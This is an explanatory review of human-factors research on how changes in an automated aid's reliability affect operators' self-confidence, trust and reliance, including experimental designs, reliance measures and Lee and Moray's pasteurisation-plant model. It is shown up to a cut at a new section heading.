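# How changes in automation reliability affect operators' self-confidence and their reliance on automation

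## Reliability, trust and self-confidence: the terms and the competing predictions

Much automated equipment works well most of the time but sometimes fails, so the people who use it have to decide when to rely on it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, explain those decisions largely by how good a person thinks the machine is and how good they think they are at the same job. A machine's performance can change when engineers update the software, sensors wear out, or the system is used in a different setting. People's opinion of the machine probably follows its performance, at least roughly. It is less obvious whether their opinion of their own ability changes too, and there are plausible reasons to expect it to rise, fall, or stay the same.

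Suppose a quality inspector marks machine parts as sound or faulty from photographs, and is right 75% of the time when working alone. A computer aid shows its own verdict beside each photograph, and for the first few weeks it is right 90% of the time. Then the factory changes its lighting, and the aid's accuracy drops to 60%. The inspector's eyesight and training haven't changed, but the inspector may now think less of the aid, judge their own skill differently, or both, and will treat the aid's next verdict accordingly.

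### The terms

Lee and See define automation in *Trust in automation* as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. The operator is the person who works with it, whether in a control room or as an inspector. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, described how operators in control rooms stop controlling the process directly and instead manage a mixture of automatic and manual control.

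Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation gives the right answer or does its job correctly. For the inspector's aid, it is 90% at first and 60% later. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) point out in *Understanding Is Key* that the word can also mean freedom from breakdowns, and they use "competence" for making correct decisions. The inspector's aid never crashes, but it gives more wrong answers than it used to.

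Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust is only one of the things that lead to reliance. An operator can trust a system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Operators can also rely on automation to different degrees. The British railway signallers whom Balfe and colleagues studied work with a system that sets train routes automatically. They can disable it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does, and leave it running everywhere else.

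Self-confidence, in this field, means the operator's belief that they can do the particular task well themselves, not general self-esteem. Researchers define the related term "self-efficacy" differently. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, treat it as an enduring personality trait, in contrast to self-confidence, which changes from moment to moment. Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, uses it for a judgement of how well one can carry out the actions that a situation demands, and measures it task by task. Bandura's meaning is very close to what automation researchers call self-confidence, so his theory applies directly to the inspector.

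Trust is well calibrated when it matches the aid's reliability, and self-confidence is well calibrated when it matches the person's own accuracy. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. An inspector who judges the aid's long-run reliability well may still trust it too much for a while after a change in lighting makes it less reliable.

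### Automation that takes control and automation that gives advice

Lee and See consider four types of automation, which acquire information, analyse it, select a decision or carry out an action. The distinction that matters most for self-confidence is between automation that takes over control, such as a controller that runs a pump, and automation that gives advice, such as a display that cues possible targets, or the inspector's aid. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* makes a related distinction between *static* automation, which is always present, and *dynamic* automation, where somebody, typically the operator, decides whether it is present.

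Operators get different evidence depending on whether automation advises them or controls the process. An inspector sees an aid's verdict whether or not they follow it, but an operator running a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have done. Gao and Lee give the example of a photocopier's sorting function, whose quality people can see only when they use it. An operator who stops using a controller may therefore never find out that it has improved.

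How operators use automation also affects what they learn about their own skill. An operator who hands the pump to the controller gets no new evidence about their manual control. An inspector who judges each photograph before seeing the aid's output keeps practising, but may learn little about how good their judgments are unless they are told the right answers.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undercut the benefits of installing them. For the inspector, misuse would be always following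 the aid when it is 60% reliable, and disuse would be ignoring it when it is 90% reliable.

Operators can misuse or disuse automation because they misjudge either the automation or themselves. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the value of the automated or the manual option as one of the causes. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) write in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that operators who neglect a good alarm system may trust it too little, or they may be overconfident, meaning surer of their own decisions than their accuracy warrants.

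### The confidence-versus-trust rule

The confidence-versus-trust rule is the hypothesis that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise do the task themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer set it out in this form for alarm systems, and Lee had earlier studied the same two beliefs in operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant. When both beliefs are well calibrated, the rule is a sensible policy because it assigns the task to whichever of the operator and the automation does it better. But it is a simplification, because workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation also influence the intention to rely, according to Lee and See. The rule also depends on people being able to weigh trust and self-confidence on a common scale.

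An example shows why self-confidence matters so much under the rule. A well-calibrated inspector who judges 75 photographs in 100 correctly without help has self-confidence of 75. While the aid is right 90 times in 100, the inspector's trust is 90, so they follow it. When the aid's accuracy drops to 60, trust falls to 60, below self-confidence, and the inspector goes back to their own judgement. But if the bad weeks also lower the inspector's self-confidence to 55, trust still exceeds it. The inspector then keeps following an aid that they correctly regard as poor, and gets 60 photographs in 100 right instead of 75. A researcher who measured only trust would miss the problem, because the inspector's trust still matches the aid's accuracy.

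The same thing can happen with an improving aid. If trust rises from 60 to 90, as it should, but self-confidence rises to 95 over the same weeks, the inspector ignores an aid that now performs better than they do.

### Four predictions

Which of these explanations is right depends on what people take as evidence of their own ability. Each of four assumptions about that evidence leads to a different prediction. The last column of the table assumes that people follow the confidence-versus-trust rule.

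| Prediction | Self-confidence when the aid gets worse | Self-confidence when the aid gets better | Reliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint results | Falls | Rises | Changes little, because both beliefs move together |
| Comparison | Rises | Falls | Swings sharply away from a failing aid and towards an improving one |
| Credit and blame | Falls if people blame themselves, holds if they blame the aid | Rises if people credit themselves, holds if they credit the aid | Depends on who gets the credit or blame |
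| Own skill | Stays the same | Stays the same | Follows trust alone |

The joint-results prediction is based on the fact that an inspector with an aid mostly sees what the two achieve together. If the inspector adopts the aid's verdict in a random half of the cases where they disagree, then in a two-way choice their final accuracy is midway between their own and the aid's. That is 82.5% with the good aid and 67.5% with the poor one, while their unaided accuracy stays at 75%. An inspector who judges their own ability by the final results will therefore overestimate it when the aid is good and underestimate it when the aid is poor. This follows Bandura's more general account, in which successes raise people's belief in their ability and repeated failures lower it.

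*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a conceptual paper about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, offers a recent version. Koch argues that people who work with such a model update their view of themselves based on the quality of the output rather than on independent signs of competence. The effect should be weaker where people do have such signs, for example through expertise in the subject, outside feedback or deliberate reflection. The argument concerns AI that improves the output. Extending it to an aid that gets worse is natural but requires a further assumption, since people may be quicker to take credit for a good result than to accept blame for a bad one.

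The comparison prediction is that operators judge their own skill by comparing it with the aid's. Suppose an inspector who is right on 75% of photographs gets outcome feedback (they learn after each photograph whether they were correct), and their mistakes are independent of the aid's. When the aid is 90% accurate, the two disagree on 30 photographs in 100, and the inspector is wrong in three-quarters of those disagreements. When the aid is 60% accurate, they disagree on 45, and the inspector is right in two-thirds. The inspector's self-confidence should therefore rise when the aid gets worse and fall when it gets better, even though their skill hasn't changed. As a result, reliance should change more than trust alone would predict, and it can change too much. If the aid's accuracy had dropped only to 80%, it would still be more accurate than the inspector, but an inspector who had come to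 believe they were right 85% of the time would stop using it.

There are two reasons to doubt this prediction. First, without outcome feedback, a disagreement between inspector and aid does not show which is wrong. A failing aid produces more disagreements, and an inspector who still trusts it may take them as signs of their own error and lose self-confidence. Second, in Bandura's account of learning from other people, seeing someone similar succeed can raise an observer's belief in their own ability, and seeing someone of similar competence fail despite high effort lowers it. If people regard an aid as a similar peer, a good aid should raise their self-confidence. Probably few inspectors think of a computer this way, but the comparison prediction depends on their not doing so.

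Attribution is psychologists' term for judging whether a success or failure was due to the operator or to the automation. The attribution prediction is that self-confidence responds only to results that operators attribute to themselves. Bandura describes judging one's own ability as an inference that weighs personal against situational factors, and holds that failures do more damage when they do not reflect adverse external circumstances. A faulty aid is such a circumstance if the operator recognises the fault. An inspector who takes credit for successes and blames the aid for failures will gain self-confidence when the aid improves and lose none when it fails. They should stop using a failing aid promptly and be slow to rely on an improved one. An inspector who credits the aid for successes and blames themselves for failures will readily rely on an improving aid, and may keep following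 a failing one.

The credit-and-blame prediction is hard to refute unless researchers measure whom people credit and blame, because attribution could explain self-confidence that changes with the aid's reliability as well as self-confidence that stays flat. The prediction does suggest that the order of changes in reliability could matter. Bandura expects repeated failures to do the most harm when they come early, so an aid that starts at 60% reliability and improves might affect its user's self-confidence more than one that starts at 90% and gets worse.

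The simplest prediction, the own-skill prediction, is that the inspector's self-confidence should not change, because their unaided accuracy is 75% before and after the lighting changes. Gao and Lee make this assumption in a mathematical model of reliance, where self-confidence depends on the operator's belief about their own manual capability, and belief about the automation's capability affects only trust. The inspector then stops using the aid when trust falls below 75 and resumes when it rises above 75.

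Even so, a change in the aid could affect self-confidence indirectly. In one version of Gao and Lee's model, operators get evidence of their manual capability only while they are in manual control, and their belief about it drifts back to its initial level during long periods of automatic control. Skill can also change. An inspector who has worked through several hundred photographs may have become better at the job, and would then be right to feel more confident, whether the aid had improved or deteriorated.

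## How the experiments vary reliability and measure self-confidence and reliance

To find out whether an aid's reliability changes people's self-confidence, researchers control how often the aid is right and ask people how confident they are in themselves as they work. Most of the experiments consist of many short trials, grouped into blocks. Each trial requires a single judgement, like judging one of the inspector's photographs. The researchers know the right answer on every trial, so they can decide in advance when and how often the aid will be wrong.

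### Schedules of reliability

The simplest schedule gives different groups aids of different fixed reliability. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products as intact or faulty with help from an alarm system. The system was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half, and the pictures were difficult enough that an unaided student's accuracy would fall between the two. Because everyone gets the same amount of practice, a difference between such groups probably comes from the aid. The comparison can show that people with a good aid end up more confident than people with a poor one. But since no participant sees their aid change, we need a further assumption to conclude that one person's self-confidence would move if their aid got better or worse.

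Switching an aid's reliability partway through an experiment directly tests how people respond to the change. *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which people classified ships with an aid that went from high to low reliability, or from low to high. A large switch is easy to notice and allows each person to be compared before and after it, but it shows little about how people respond to small changes.

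Other experiments change reliability gradually. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) raised an aid's reliability from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, one step per block of 50 trials, and lowered it in the same steps for another group. Gradual changes like these resemble software that improves with updates or a sensor that wears out, and they show whether self-confidence follows reliability across the whole range. But people may not notice a single step, because a drop from 80% to 70% only raises the number of errors in a block from 10 to 15.

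In a sudden-fault design, the aid works well, fails for a while and then recovers. *Interacting with fallible AI* compares the phases before, during and after a run of errors. Performance returned to its earlier level once the errors stopped, but reported trust did not. An experiment that ended during the fault would have missed this difference. Self-confidence might also be slow to recover, so researchers need to keep measuring it after the aid is working again.

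### Separating reliability from practice and fatigue

People get better at a task with practice, and they also get tired or bored. If an aid's reliability only increases during a session, it rises along with the participant's experience, and analyzing that group alone can't separate their effects.

Running the schedule in both directions helps separate the effect of the aid from the effect of practice. Suppose practice raises self-confidence by 6 points over a session, and the change in the aid raises it by another 4 if the aid improves or lowers it by 4 if the aid deteriorates. The group with the improving aid gains 10 points and the group with the deteriorating aid gains 2. A researcher who ran only the second group would conclude that a failing aid makes people slightly more confident. With both groups, the average gain of 6 is the effect of practice, and half the difference between the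 gains, 4, is the effect of the aid. A stepped experiment should therefore test whether the two groups' ratings change differently over time (statisticians call this an interaction between group and block). A rise that both groups share is more likely to come from practice.

This calculation assumes that practice affects both groups equally, which may be wrong. An inspector who starts with a perfect aid can follow it without examining the photographs closely, and so may learn less from the early blocks than one who starts with a useless aid.

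Another check is to include a group whose aid never changes in reliability. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a ship-classification experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which some participants had an aid that stayed 75% reliable. These participants accepted more of its advice as the experiment went on.

Researchers can also measure unaided skill more than once. The mine-detection experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* included two blocks of 50 trials without automation to show how the novices' own performance changed. It also counterbalanced the order of its two aided blocks, so some participants used one version of the aid first and some the other. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, instead kept adjusting the difficulty of the task for each person to hold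 unaided accuracy near 71%. This largely removes the effect of practice on accuracy, though participants may still notice the task getting harder.

Counterbalancing cancels practice effects on average, but it can't remove people's memory of an unreliable aid. In the ship-classification experiments, experiencing low reliability could lower people's later estimates of the automation's reliability.

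### Measuring self-confidence

Every ten trials, Holland and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with the statement "I am confident in my abilities to perform this task" on a slider from 0 to 100. The question takes seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it dozens of times and plot how the answer changes. But a participant who sets the slider at 80 hasn't predicted that they will get 80% of trials right, so the score alone can't show whether they are overconfident. The confidence-versus-trust rule also requires a self-confidence score of 80 to be equal to a trust score of 80 on a similar slider, and it is hard to say whether it is.

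A rating for each decision avoids that difficulty. Pescetelli and Yeung briefly showed people two boxes of dots and asked which held more. People answered on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", then heard an adviser's opinion and answered again. Because the scale expresses a chance of being right, researchers can check whether the ratings are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% certainty should be correct. The rating before the advice also reflects only the person's own judgement. However, this rating depends on how hard the picture was, and a person can be unsure about one picture without thinking they are bad at the task.

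In a third method, people estimate how well they have done over many decisions. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, studied how people form these overall estimates from their confidence in single decisions. People who got no outcome feedback gave lower estimates of their performance than people who got it on every trial, although they performed equally well. Overall estimates are close to what automation researchers mean by self-confidence, and researchers can compare them with actual scores.

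All three methods become ambiguous once people have an aid. The statement "I am confident in my abilities to perform this task" could refer to participants' ability to judge the colours or photographs alone, or to their ability to do the task with the aid. Holland and colleagues first presented the statement after a practice block without automation, when it could only refer to unaided ability. They kept the same wording over the next 300 trials, but participants may have come to interpret it differently.

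The two readings lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. If people are rating their unaided ability, ratings that stay the same when reliability changes are consistent with good calibration. If they are rating their performance with the aid, constant ratings mean that they haven't noticed a large change in their results. Similarly, a rise in ratings could reflect a mistaken belief about their own skill or a correct belief about what they achieve with the aid.

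Wiczorek and Meyer accept that confidence ratings made after working with their alarm system may combine the person's abilities with the system's. Their students rated their confidence in the decisions they had made during the previous block, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.48 after working alone. It rose to 4.0 among students who then had the better alarm system and outcome feedback, and did not change significantly in the other groups. If the later rating does include the system's abilities, these students' higher confidence was justified, because they had also become much better at telling faulty products from intact ones with the system's help. However, confidence in aided decisions doesn't always vary with the aid's quality. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports no difference in confidence in decisions between high-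 and low-reliability automation.

Self-confidence ratings can be ambiguous even when participants give them both before and after the task. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked participants "How confident are you in planning this event?" beforehand and "How confident were you in planning this event?" afterwards. Someone who had used an AI system's plan could reasonably take the second question to be about the plan they submitted, rather than their own ability to plan. It would be clearer to ask people how many of the next 50 trials they would get right with the aid switched off.

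### Measuring reliance

Where automation takes over control, researchers can record the share of time the system spends in automatic mode, or how often the operator switches it on. These measures can give different results. In an hour-long session, an operator who leaves a controller on for half an hour and one who turns it on and off every minute may both spend half their time in automatic mode, but only the second repeatedly decides whether to use it. A long stretch in one mode may also reflect habit or a heavy workload more than a judgement about whether the operator or the automation performs better.

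People can also choose whether to get advice. Colombatto and colleagues gave participants a button to request the AI system's suggestions. They also measured how similar each finished plan was to the suggested text, because people can use only part of a suggested plan.

For advice on yes-or-no questions, a common measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the aid's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found it in 8 of the 22 studies it reviewed. Agreement overstates reliance because people who ignore the aid still match its answers some of the time. It can also rise with the aid's reliability when reliance has not changed. For example, a person who never looks at the aid and is right on 65% of two-choice trials will agree with a 50% reliable aid on 50% of trials and with a perfect aid on 65%, if the person's errors are unrelated to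 the aid's.

The switch rate removes this problem by counting only the trials on which the person's first answer differs from the aid's advice. It requires people to answer, see the advice and then answer again, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies in the review. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't infer reliance from what the person does next. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that knowing the person's own prediction lets researchers compare the final result with what the person alone, the aid alone, or the best combination of the two would have achieved.

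Studies calculate the rate differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides switches by initial disagreements, as Holland and colleagues do. Raees and Papangelis describe the measure more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If switches are divided by all trials, switching can seem to fall as the aid improves, even when a person treats disagreements the same way. For example, suppose the person who is right 65% of the time switches in half of all disagreements. With a 50% reliable aid, they disagree on 50 trials in 100 and switch on 25. With a perfect aid, they disagree on only 35 and switch on 17 or 18.

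Holland and colleagues suggest that asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice could change how they see the advice in relation to their own performance. Answering first also makes them practise the task on every trial, which an operator with a real aid might not do.

### Alarms and silence

For alarm systems, researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrower sense, which is not acting when it is silent. An operator can have good reason to do one and not the other. In an example Schuler works through, a system monitors 100 events, of which 40 are real hazards. It catches 32 hazards, misses 8 and gives 24 false alarms, so it is right 68% of the time overall. When it sounds, it is right 32 times out of 56 (57%), and when it is silent, it is right 36 times out of 44 (82%). A sensible operator might therefore double-check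 the alarms but take no action when the system is silent.

Two experiments with equally reliable aids may give participants quite different experiences, because the aids can make different mixes of errors. The mine-detection experiment kept its aid 83% reliable in both aided blocks but changed the errors from 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 trials to 12 false alarms and 5 misses.

Wiczorek and Meyer measure compliance and reliance on the all-clear as changes in a criterion, c, calculated from each student's decisions. The more reluctant a student is to call a product faulty, the higher c is. Compliance is c when the student works alone minus c when the system shows a red "Sort out" cue. Reliance on the all-clear is c when the system shows a green "Pass" cue minus c when the student works alone. A student who ignores the system scores zero on both. When operators can look up more information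 about an alarm, researchers also need to record checking separately, because an operator who checks has neither followed nor dismissed the alarm. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that operators checked more often when the automation performed worse.

### Why final accuracy is a poor substitute

The accuracy of the final answer is the easiest thing to record, and 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report it. If accuracy rises as the aid improves, people must be using the aid at least sometimes, unless their own skill has also improved. The rise doesn't show how much they use the aid or whether they are using it more. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two-thirds of the recommendations of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy can range from 33.3%,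 if they overrule the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they overrule it only when it is wrong.

A formula shows how the aid's reliability gets into the final score. Let p be the person's unaided accuracy, r the aid's reliability and s the switch rate. Assume a two-choice task, errors that are independent of each other, and a person who switches equally often whether the aid is right or wrong and never abandons an answer that the aid shares. Then

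aided accuracy = pr + p(1 − r)(1 − s) + (1 − p)rs

The term pr covers trials where the person and the aid are both right, so the person keeps the answer. The next term covers trials where the person is right, the aid is wrong, and the person keeps their answer. The last covers trials where the person is wrong, the aid is right, and the person switches. When both are wrong, they have picked the same wrong answer, so the person keeps it. The table shows the results over 400 trials for a person with p = 0.65 and s = 0.5.

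| Correct final answers | Aid right half the time (r = 0.5) | Aid always right (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 130 | 260 |
| Person was right and kept their answer | 65 of 130 | No such trials |
| Person was wrong and switched | 35 of 70 | 70 of 140 |
| Total | 230 (57.5%) | 330 (82.5%) |

Aided accuracy rises by 25 points, although the person is no more skilled and follows the aid in the same share of disagreements. A researcher who measured reliance by final accuracy would wrongly conclude that reliance had grown. With the poor aid, the person scores below the 65% they would get alone.

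The switch rate also has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish switches that correct an error from switches that introduce one. With the 50% reliable aid, the person switches on 100 of 200 disagreements. If they could tell when the aid was right, those 100 switches could include all 70 that correct an error, and accuracy would be 75%. If all 100 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, accuracy would be 40%. Many recent studies therefore report both how often people switch when the aid is right and they are wrong, and how often they keep their answer when they are right and the aid is wrong.

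### What people can learn with and without outcome feedback

Without outcome feedback, the person in the example never sees the 57.5% or the 82.5%, only how often the aid agrees with them. In a block of 50 trials, the aid agrees on 25 when its reliability is 50% and on 32 or 33 when it is perfect. Each 10-point increase in reliability adds one or two agreements per block, which few people would notice. They also can't tell from the agreement rate who is right. A 65% rate could equally come from a perfect aid and a person who is right 65% of the time, or from a perfect person and an aid that is right 65% of the time.

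People can judge an aid better if they consider how sure they were of their own answers. Someone who is certain of an answer can infer that an aid that disagrees is probably wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback could tell more accurate advisers from less accurate ones, as this strategy predicts. The strategy misleads people when the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as they do, because they take agreement on a wrong answer as confirmation. It also depends on people's confidence in their own answers, so it is better suited to judging the aid than to correcting a mistaken view of oneself.

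With outcome feedback, a person could keep three scores: 65% for their first answers, 50% or 100% for the aid, and 57.5% or 82.5% for their final answers. Someone who tracks their first answers will learn that their skill hasn't changed, but someone who remembers only how often they were told "correct" may judge themselves by the joint results. This may depend on things such as whether participants commit to a first answer and whether the feedback is about that answer or the final one. In Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned whether they had been accurate and what the true answer was.

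In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, people who got more frequent positive feedback gave higher estimates of their overall performance, and people who got more frequent negative feedback gave lower ones, while accuracy stayed the same. An aid that becomes more reliable could have a similar effect when feedback concerns the final answer, because operators would see more "correct" messages.

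Participants in a no-feedback group may still have received feedback earlier. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, all the students received it during training, both when working alone and when using the alarm system, but only half continued to receive it in the main blocks. The other half already had some evidence of their own accuracy and the system's, unlike participants who never learn the right answers.

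## Simulations in which operators choose manual or automatic control

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators choose between manual and automatic control. They used a simulated plant that pasteurises juice, which means heating it enough to make it safe without burning it. Operators decided, without advice, how much of the plant to run by hand. They also rated their trust in the automation and, in later experiments, their confidence in their own manual control.

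### The pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first experiment, which Lee and Moray published in 1992. Operators could set each of the plant's two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose a little while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

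A pump that responds inaccurately presumably hinders manual control too, so these faults may not have made the automation any worse relative to the operator. The first experiment also concerned only trust. In the second experiment of his dissertation, Lee had operators rate both their trust and their self-confidence, and compared these ratings with their use of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment repeated this with different faults, and the fourth examined which information operators looked at while running the plant.

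Katrina See's 2002 experiment, which Gao and Lee describe in detail, separated the two kinds of fault. It used a later version of the plant, in which operators control the pump that feeds in the juice, the steam pump and the heater. They try to produce as much as possible without burning the juice or having to recycle it. Changes to the settings take time to affect the product.

Twenty-four people ran See's plant for 38 trials of four minutes each. Every trial began in automatic mode, and operators could take over at any time. The second and third days each began with six trials without faults, followed by ten trials with faults that grew larger. The faults affected automatic control on one of these days and manual control on the other, and half the operators had the automatic faults first. Some operators heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise.

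### What happened to self-confidence

Gao and Lee report average ratings for six participants who heard the informative sounds and had the manual faults first. The participants' self-confidence fell slightly when manual control was faulty and recovered slightly when the plant returned to normal. It rose much more on the later trials, when the automation was faulty and they ran the plant by hand.

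That rise is consistent with the comparison prediction, in which people think better of themselves when the machine does worse, but it could also have occurred because the faults led operators to take over and see how well they performed manually. Gao and Lee point out that operators could observe their manual performance only after disengaging the automation. Suppose an operator could achieve 80% of the best possible output by hand but expects to manage only 60%. As long as the automation works well, the operator leaves it on and has no reason to revise that estimate. When a fault makes them take over, they discover that they can achieve 80%, and their self-confidence rises even if they never compare themselves with the automation. Gao and Lee's decision model reproduces the rise in this way, from operators' experience of manual control alone.

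Researchers could separate the two explanations by assigning two groups to manual control for the same number of trials, one after using faulty automation and the other after using reliable automation. If operators are only learning about their own skill, both groups should gain the same amount of self-confidence. If they are comparing themselves with the machine, the group that saw it fail should gain more.

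The small fall in self-confidence during manual faults is also ambiguous. Operators may have blamed the equipment, as the credit-and-blame prediction allows, because a plant's failure to respond properly to manual commands is weak evidence about the operator's skill. Or they may have seen little of the manual faults, since every trial started in automatic mode and the automation was working. People also differed in ways the average does not show. In the group that heard noise and had manual faults first, one participant's self-confidence fell drastically when the faults began, unlike everyone else's.

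### Why operators are slow to change control

Trust and reliance both show inertia, meaning they depend on their recent values as well as on current events. Lee found that a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault passed or continued. Operators who had been running a pump automatically also tended to keep doing so after their ratings had begun to favour manual control.

In See's experiment, participants generally spent a whole trial in either manual or automatic mode. As the faults in the automation grew, more and more of them switched to manual. A group's use of automation can therefore decline smoothly even when each operator switches abruptly, because operators switch at different times.

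Part of the delay occurs because operators' beliefs change slowly, and better information shortens the delay. In See's study, operators who heard sounds linked to the state of the plant had better-calibrated trust, and both their trust and their reliance had less inertia.

The effort of switching may also play a part. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* cites research in which people who could choose between several levels of automation tended to pick one and stick with it. It also cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues (1995), in which participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers did, in part because switching took them less mental effort. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an earlier experiment by Harris and colleagues in which tired participants were less likely to engage automation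 even when they were supposed to use it. A tired operator could therefore leave the automation off without being more self-confident or trusting the machine less.

Operators can also be slow to return to automation that has recovered. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover when the automation controlling a pump became more reliable. Gao and Lee contrast this with two other studies, in which participants resumed using automation as soon as it was working again. They suggest that the difference could depend on whether people can see how well the automation would perform while they are not using it, which someone running a pump by hand cannot do.

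In his fourth experiment, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. Measuring reliance by the share of time in automatic mode can miss this response, which falls between full reliance and switching to manual control. An operator who leaves a suspect controller on but checks it every few seconds appears as reliant as one who leaves it on without checking.

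### The time-series equation

Lee and Moray summarised the relationship between the ratings and the use of automation in an equation that predicts each trial partly from the one before:

% automatic(t) = φ × % automatic(t − 1) + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence)(t) + A₂ × individual bias + noise

The left-hand side is the percentage of trial t during which the operator uses the automatic controller. The first term on the right represents inertia. If φ is 0, earlier use has no effect, and the closer φ is to 1, the more strongly operators tend to repeat what they did in the previous trial.

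The second term is a graded version of the confidence-versus-trust rule. It adds A₁ percentage points to the use of automation in that trial for each point by which trust exceeds self-confidence, and subtracts A₁ for each point by which trust falls short. The third term allows for operators who use automation more or less than others with the same ratings. In his third experiment, Lee found that these biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. The noise term covers everything else that affects use from trial to trial.

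As an invented example, suppose operators rate both trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100, φ is 0.7, A₁ is 0.6, and an operator's bias contributes 15 percentage points. While trust exceeds self-confidence by 20 points, use settles at 90%, because 0.7 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 + 15 = 90. Then a fault causes self-confidence to exceed trust by 20 points. Predicted use drops to 0.7 × 90 − 0.6 × 20 + 15, or 66%, on the next trial and keeps falling towards 10%. The table compares this operator with one who has no inertia but whose use starts and ends at the same levels.

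| Trials since the ratings reversed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of automation with φ = 0.7 | 90% | 66% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| Use of automation with φ = 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

After two trials, the first operator still uses the automation about half the time, although they would now rather trust themselves. A researcher who stopped measuring then would underestimate how much the change in beliefs affects use. When φ is 0.7, use eventually changes by more than three times as much as it does on the first trial.

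The equation treats use as a percentage that varies smoothly, which fits poorly with operators who spend whole trials in one mode. For these operators, the prediction is better read as an average over many people or trials. Gao and Lee note that an S-shaped curve describes the relationship between the ratings and use better than a straight line, because most operators choose fully automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence and fully manual control when their self-confidence is higher.

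### What the good fit does and doesn't establish

In Lee's second experiment, the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. In his third experiment, the model also described operators' behaviour under different faults. This is a close fit for a model of human behaviour, but it isn't good evidence that self-confidence causes reliance.

The percentages describe all the terms together, so they don't show how much the ratings contribute. To measure that, we would need to know how well the model fits without the ratings. If an operator leaves the heater on automatic for twenty consecutive trials, the previous trial predicts the next one perfectly, whatever the operator believes. The bias term can also explain a lot when people differ in their habits. Trust alone usually predicts little. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty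 on automation use* reviews studies of various kinds of automation and finds an average correlation of 0.13 between trust and use, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variance. Some individual experiments found much higher correlations, reaching 0.71 in one by Muir and Moray.

Using the difference between trust and self-confidence also obscures whether self-confidence contributes to the equation's fit. If an operator's self-confidence stays at 6 on a ten-point scale while their trust varies between 3 and 9, the difference varies between −3 and +3, entirely because of trust. The equation could fit this operator very well even though their self-confidence never changed. Entering the two ratings as separate terms would show whether changes in self-confidence improve predictions based on trust alone.

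Operators' choice of control could also affect their beliefs. See's operators became more confident while they were running the plant by hand, so manual control may have raised their self-confidence rather than the other way round. Relying on automation could similarly raise trust, since people may want to trust what they already depend on, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989. Operators in the 1992 experiment rated their trust after each trial. If later experiments did the same, the ratings for trial t came after the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

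Finally, a fault can separately affect operators' beliefs and their use of the automation. An operator who sees the juice about to burn may take over immediately to prevent it, and only afterwards decide that the automation is untrustworthy and that their own control was good. Ratings of trust and self-confidence would then change together with use of the automation, even if neither the ratings nor the use influenced the other.

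A stronger test would change people's self-confidence without changing the automation. For example, researchers could make the manual task go worse for some participants than for others and see whether those participants used the automation more.

### Separate errors in a route planner

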